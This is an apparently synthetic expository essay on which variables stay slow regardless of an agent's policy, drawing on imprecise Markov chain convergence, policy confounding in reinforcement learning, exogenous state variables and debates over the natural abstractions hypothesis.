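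The highest attainable probability can be calculated backwards from the event. Let h₀(y) be 1 if the event occurs in state y and 0 otherwise, and let Q(x) be the set of distributions available in state x. Then

hₙ₊₁(x) = the largest value, over all q in Q(x), of the sum over y of q(y)hₙ(y).

With one step left, the agent picks the distribution most favourable to the event. With two steps left, it picks the distribution that leads to the most favourable situations for the last step, and so on. After n rounds, hₙ(x) is the highest probability that any policy can give to the event n steps after starting in x. Taking the smallest value in each round instead gives the lowest probability. De Cooman and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of steps, while listing every combination of choices would take exponentially long.

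Suppose the agent can reliably stay put, but the door is stiff, so at each step the agent can cross with any probability from 0 to 0.1. An agent that starts in A can stay there, which makes its probability of being in A after t steps 1. If it instead tries to leave at every step and then stays in B, that probability falls to 0.9ᵗ. Likewise, an agent that starts in B can make its probability of being in A after t steps anything from 0 to 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

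| Steps | Attainable probability of A, starting in A | Attainable probability of A, starting in B | Gap between the upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.48 to 1 | 0 to 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 14 | 0.23 to 1 | 0 to 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.005 to 1 | 0 to 0.995 | 0.005 |

After t steps, the upper ends differ by 0.9ᵗ, and so do the lower ends, so both gaps are below a quarter after 14 steps. In the long run, the agent can give A any probability, wherever it began.

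### When the range forgets

De Cooman and colleagues prove that the starting point is eventually forgotten under a fairly weak condition, as long as the same options are available at every step. The condition has two parts. First, there must be a group of states that the agent could be in at any sufficiently late step, wherever it started. Second, from any state outside the group, no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids the group forever. The highest and lowest attainable expectations of any function of the state then approach limits that don't depend on the starting point.

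The building with the stiff door meets the condition, and the group contains both rooms. A building where the agent must switch rooms at every step fails the first part of the condition, because the agent can be in A only at odd steps or only at even ones, depending on where it started.

The partner who never forgives fails the second part. The agent can cause the partner to defect permanently from any starting point, but it can also avoid this for ever by always cooperating. An agent that has not yet defected can make the probability that the partner cooperates in future anything from 0 to 1, but after a defection that probability can only be 0, and this difference never fades. If the agent sometimes defects by accident, however, no policy can avoid the partner's permanent defection for ever, so the condition holds and the difference fades.

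De Cooman and colleagues show that the theorem's condition holds if all long enough products of transition tables are scrambling. The condition can also hold without scrambling, because a reliable way of staying put prevents scrambling, but the range can still converge. They also consider the scrambling condition hard to interpret and to check in practice.

The theorem allows the agent's choices to depend on its whole history. Memory doesn't widen the range from a given start, because the backward calculation shows that the best choice depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. But it does let the agent choose differently after different starts. De Cooman and colleagues give an example equivalent to two steps in the building with the stiff door. An agent with memory can have a 19% probability of ending up in the other room from either start, by trying to cross until it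 succeeds and then staying. Without memory, a policy that achieves 19% from A can achieve at most 9% from B. An agent in B before the second step should stay if it has just arrived and try to leave if it started there, but without memory it can't tell which it did.

### Lost influence and lost information

Even when the agent's range of options no longer depends on where it started, information about the start may remain. After 50 steps in the building with the stiff door, the agent's choice of policy can give it almost any probability of being in either room, wherever it started. But if it has stayed put throughout, its current room is the one it started in.

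De Cooman and colleagues had in mind modellers, for whom a range from 0 to 1 means complete ignorance because the chain could be doing anything. When an agent chooses its actions, the same range means that it has complete control, which it can use to preserve information. The range is therefore useful in planning, for working out how long a present position will limit later choices, but not for deciding which details of the present a summary can safely leave out.

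The measure also differs from reaching time. The agent that jumps to a random one of 1,000 rooms at each step needs 1,000 steps on average to reach a particular room, but its attainable range stops depending on the start after one step. This agent has only one possible action, so the range is a single number and the theorem reduces to ordinary convergence. With reliable actions in the two-room world, the range is also the same from both starts after one step, but it then runs from 0 to 1.

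The width of the range of attainable probabilities determines how much information a remembering agent can preserve, because the agent can aim for the highest probability of an event after one start and the lowest after another. In the building that keeps crossing probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the range for being in A is 0.1 to 0.9 from either room after a single step. Its width is 0.8, the same difference that the agent with the note maintained forever. With the stiff door, the difference can stay at 1. For the jumping agent it is 0 after one step, because the agent's choices don't affect where it lands. All agents, including those with perfect memory, are therefore bound to forget their start with respect to a later event only if the range for that event shrinks to the same single value from every start, which means that the agent cannot influence the event in the long run.

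## Variables that stay slow whatever the agent does

Measuring distance in time was meant to identify the variables that persist, since a summary should keep those. But a variable's persistence can be *world-made* or *agent-made*. If a record shows that a door has stayed shut for a year, its persistence is world-made if the frame has warped so badly that nobody can open it, and agent-made if the occupant prefers to keep it shut. The record looks the same in both cases, but only the warped door would stay shut if the occupant's habits changed.

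### Habits that look like facts

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show how a learning agent can confuse a variable that no action can change with one that persists because of its own policy. Their agents saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, telling them which of two goals at the far end would give a reward of 1. The other goal gave −1. The agents saw the signal only once, but they always saw their own location. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location soon reveals which goal is correct. The correct goal and the path both then persist for the rest of the run, although the agent could leave the path and cannot change the correct goal.

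The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agents from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the right goal. They had learned to rely on their location and ignore the signal.

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. It occurs when a prediction based on some variables would change if we set those variables ourselves instead of letting the policy determine them. For example, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns 1. If we put an agent there, it may earn 1 or lose 1, because its signal may have been purple.

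More varied experience helped. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which can come from many earlier policies. It still did well on the ice with a store of 100,000 experiences, but did worse with only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also solved the problem in this maze. Random actions weren't always enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door. The researchers designed these small environments to produce the effect, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere.

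Another remedy is to describe the state by variables that predict the reward and the next state after any action, even in places the agent avoids. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) points out that such a description doesn't depend on the agent's policy. In the maze, it consists of the signal and the current location. But such a description doesn't determine which variables are slow. In the four corners, the room and the end both belong in the description, and how the agent moves still determines which of them persists longer.

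### Variables conserved under every action

Some variables fade at the same rate under every policy. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a method for finding *exogenous* variables, whose next values depend on their present values but not on the agent's action. The weather in the two-room world is exogenous because it changes with probability 0.001 per step whatever the agent does. If damp counts as +1 and dry as −1, the expected value after t steps is 0.998ᵗ times the starting value, even if the agent uses memory.

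Researchers often look for such variables to discard them. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) describes a setting where exogenous variables can be correlated over time in any way but don't affect the reward, so the learner can ignore them. The weather in the two-room world is more useful to know because it affects the door.

A stricter requirement is that a variable not fade at all. Its expected next value must equal its present value after every action, so for every state x and action a,

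the sum over y of P(y | x, a) · f(y) = f(x).

If the world has finitely many states and some policy can get from any state to any other, only constant functions stay slow whatever the agent does, and a constant carries no information.

To prove this, take a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. The equation holds for each action, so it also holds for the average over actions. In the induced chain, f(x) is therefore the average of f over the possible next states. This policy can follow any route that another policy could, so the chain can get from every state to every other.

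Let M be the largest value of f, and let x be a state where f equals M. The average of f over the states that can follow x is then also M. None of these states can have a value above M, so if any had a value below M, the average would be below M too. They must therefore all have the value M. The same reasoning applies to the states that can follow them, and eventually to every state, so f is constant. *Harmonic functions*, a set of notes on Markov chains, calls the general version of this result the maximum principle.

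A non-constant variable can therefore meet the requirement in a finite world only if some states can't be reached from others. The energy of the gas in a perfectly sealed box is one example, because nobody outside can change it. The correct goal in the maze is another, because no action turns a run with a green goal into one with a purple goal.

However, a single irreversible event isn't enough. The agent can itself trigger the permanent defection of the partner who never forgives, so f must have the same value before and after it and is therefore constant. But f can vary if an event has several irreversible outcomes and the agent cannot affect their probabilities. Suppose a storm will eventually blow down an old tree, to the left or to the right with equal probability, and nobody can influence the direction or lift the tree afterwards. Let f be 0 while the tree stands, −1 if it has fallen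 to the left and +1 if it has fallen to the right. The expected next value of f then always equals its present value.

The proof also requires the world to be finite. If a gambler with unlimited credit can make a fair one-dollar bet or sit out, their expected wealth stays the same under every policy, even though they can get from any whole number of dollars to any other. Their actual wealth does change, typically by about ten dollars after 100 bets.

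### How quickly any policy could change a variable

Hills and windows don't meet the strict requirement, since people can level hills and break windows. A graded version measures how quickly an agent could change a variable if it tried. Let qₜ be the highest probability, over all policies, that the variable changes within t steps from the present state. The variable's *guaranteed duration* is the largest t for which qₜ is below ½. The longer this duration, the more robustly slow the variable is.

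If no action in any state changes the variable with probability greater than δ, then qₜ is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Since δ limits the probability of change at every step regardless of history, an agent with memory cannot exceed this bound either. The guaranteed duration is 692 steps for the weather, where δ = 0.001, and 6 steps for the room in the building with the stiff door, where δ = 0.1. With reliable actions, the room's guaranteed duration is 0 because the agent can leave at once.

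This limit can be too pessimistic because it is based on the worst state. An agent holding the key might open a locked door immediately, but if the key is 200 steps from the agent's present position, the door is guaranteed to stay locked for at least 200 steps. Calculating qₜ from the present state accounts for the distance to the key.

Robust slowness also limits how fast information can disappear. Suppose the variable has different values at two starts, and qₜ is at most q from each. After t steps, the variable has the first start's value with probability at least 1 − q from the first start and at most q from the second. The total variation distance between the two cases is therefore at least 1 − 2q, whatever policy the agent follows. For the weather after 100 steps, this lower bound is 0.81, and the actual distance is 0.82.

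The ranking of variables from slowest to fastest depends on what the agent can do. Left alone, a hill, the lock on a cellar vault, a light switch and a note in an agent's memory could all stay the same for years. Suppose the hill contains 10,000 cubic metres of earth, and the agent can move 5 cubic metres a day with a spade or 1,000 with a bulldozer. The vault takes 100 days to open with hand tools, and the bulldozer can't get into the cellar. The table gives the shortest time the agent would need to change each variable.

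| Variable | Hand tools only | With a bulldozer | With the vault key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the hill | 2,000 days | 10 days | 2,000 days |
| Lock on the vault | 100 days | 100 days | a few seconds |
| Light switch | one second | one second | one second |
| Note in the agent's memory | one second | one second | one second |

The hill is more robust than the lock if the agent has hand tools, but less robust if it has a bulldozer. New tools can shorten the times in the table but never lengthen them, because the agent can choose not to use the tools. New tools can also help the agent preserve things, for example by letting it build a wall around the hill. A larger set of actions therefore widens the gap between the shortest and longest times a variable can last.

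The note is in the last row because its owner can erase it. Someone with no access to the owner's memory may be unable to change the note, so for that person it could be more robust than the hill. Similarly, if a language-model agent's software keeps every past observation and gives the agent no way to delete one, those observations are as fixed for the agent as a feature of the landscape, although a programmer could quickly clear them.

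### A property of the universe or of the observer

Wentworth argues that information at a distance is a property of the universe more than of the observer, much like the conservation of energy. Energy is conserved even in places nobody has seen, although it takes an observer to discover this. Aliens with a very different way of doing physics would still need something equivalent to energy to make correct predictions.

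Wentworth extends this argument to observers with unusual goals. Even someone who cares only about where one gas molecule will be much later can do no better than use pressure, temperature and volume, unless they can measure the starting state extremely precisely. He accepts that the useful summary depends on what an observer can measure, but he expects capable agents to overcome the limits of their senses, as people have with thermal cameras.

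This argument is strong for observers who only predict, but weaker for observers who act, as the proof about conserved functions suggests. An observer who wants to know where the molecule will be could hold it in a trap, and its current position would then be an excellent guide to its position an hour later. The energy of the gas stays fixed only as long as nobody can heat the box.

One answer is that a complete physical description of the universe includes the agent and its trap, so everyone who studies the whole system should find the same surviving information. This makes the information objective, but it still depends on behaviour, because the agent's use of the trap determines whether the molecule's position belongs in the summary.

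*Natural Abstractions* describes a later definition by Wentworth that doesn't use distance and so doesn't require a choice of layers. Information counts as redundant if it survives repeatedly redrawing each variable given all the others. This definition requires only the variables' joint probabilities, but these depend partly on the agent's policy, so redundancy does too. In Suau and colleagues' maze, each location along a trained agent's path reveals the signal, which makes the signal highly redundant. If the agent moved at random, its locations would reveal nothing about the signal.

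Wentworth answers the objection that his definitions depend on the choice of variables by arguing that physical influence is local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. The reviewers doubted that locality rules out descriptions such as a centre of mass and the distances from it, which physicists find reasonable. Locality holds under every policy, but it determines which places are neighbours, not how long anything lasts there.

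The reliance on infinite limits is harder to defend. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs finite versions, and says they have been harder to develop than he expected. *Natural Abstractions* asks whether a finite theory would give clearly separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between them. It also says that no existing theorem shows that natural abstractions are discrete, which the hypothesis requires.

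### Agents with similar bodies and tools

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when agents share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Its main example is an imagined game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. At each step, the agent can move a cursor by one square or flip the colour of the pixel under it. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square. According to the essay, if both must use short programs, the first should form the concepts of top and bottom, and the second those of rim and centre.

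Guaranteed durations don't favour either set of concepts. The number of black pixels in any region can change by at most one per step, whatever the agent does. An agent that starts inside the region needs at least 35 steps to turn the top half from all white to all black, 39 for the rim and 31 for the central square. Many other regions of similar size would take about as long. Both agents could calculate these figures and agree on them, but their goals would still determine which regions they kept track of. A large world probably contains far more robustly slow variables than any agent can use, so agents that agree about which variables are slow may still use different ones.

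A reply posted below the essay defends the hypothesis. It says that agents need similar environments but not similar goals or constraints, as long as their goals and constraints encourage fairly general abilities and the agents acquire them. If their senses differ, they only need more ability. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. On this view, each environment has a specific set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents use only some of them.

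Greater ability may help agents understand one another's concepts, but it also gives them more ways to act. More ways to act can shorten guaranteed durations and never lengthen them. For example, a civilization that can detect radio waves can probably also build bulldozers, which quickly change land that would otherwise change slowly. The development that is supposed to bring agents' concepts together could therefore leave fewer variables that are slow under every policy.

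A more modest defence of shared concepts relies on shared limits. People have similar bodies, and without machines, none of them can move a hill in a week. The hill is therefore slow under every policy open to them, whatever their goals and habits, though not under every conceivable policy. This is enough to explain why people with similar tools would treat hills, rivers and walls as fixed when they plan a day's walk.

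The defence doesn't cover every variable that such agents experience as slow. The simulated rat's slowest features changed with its pattern of movement, even though its room and its way of learning stayed the same. Agents with the same body can likewise form different habits and mistake the effects of those habits for properties of the world. To find the variables that are slow for all of them, they need to try different policies, learn from one another's records, or know enough about the environment to calculate what untried actions would do.

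Agents with different tools can have robustly slow variables in common. If a variable would be slow even for an agent with everyone's tools, it is slow for each of them, since taking tools away cannot shorten the time it takes to change. When the agents live in the same place, the combined set of tools is also the relevant one for planning. Someone who owns only a spade but lives next to the owner of a bulldozer can't count on the hill staying put for more than ten days.
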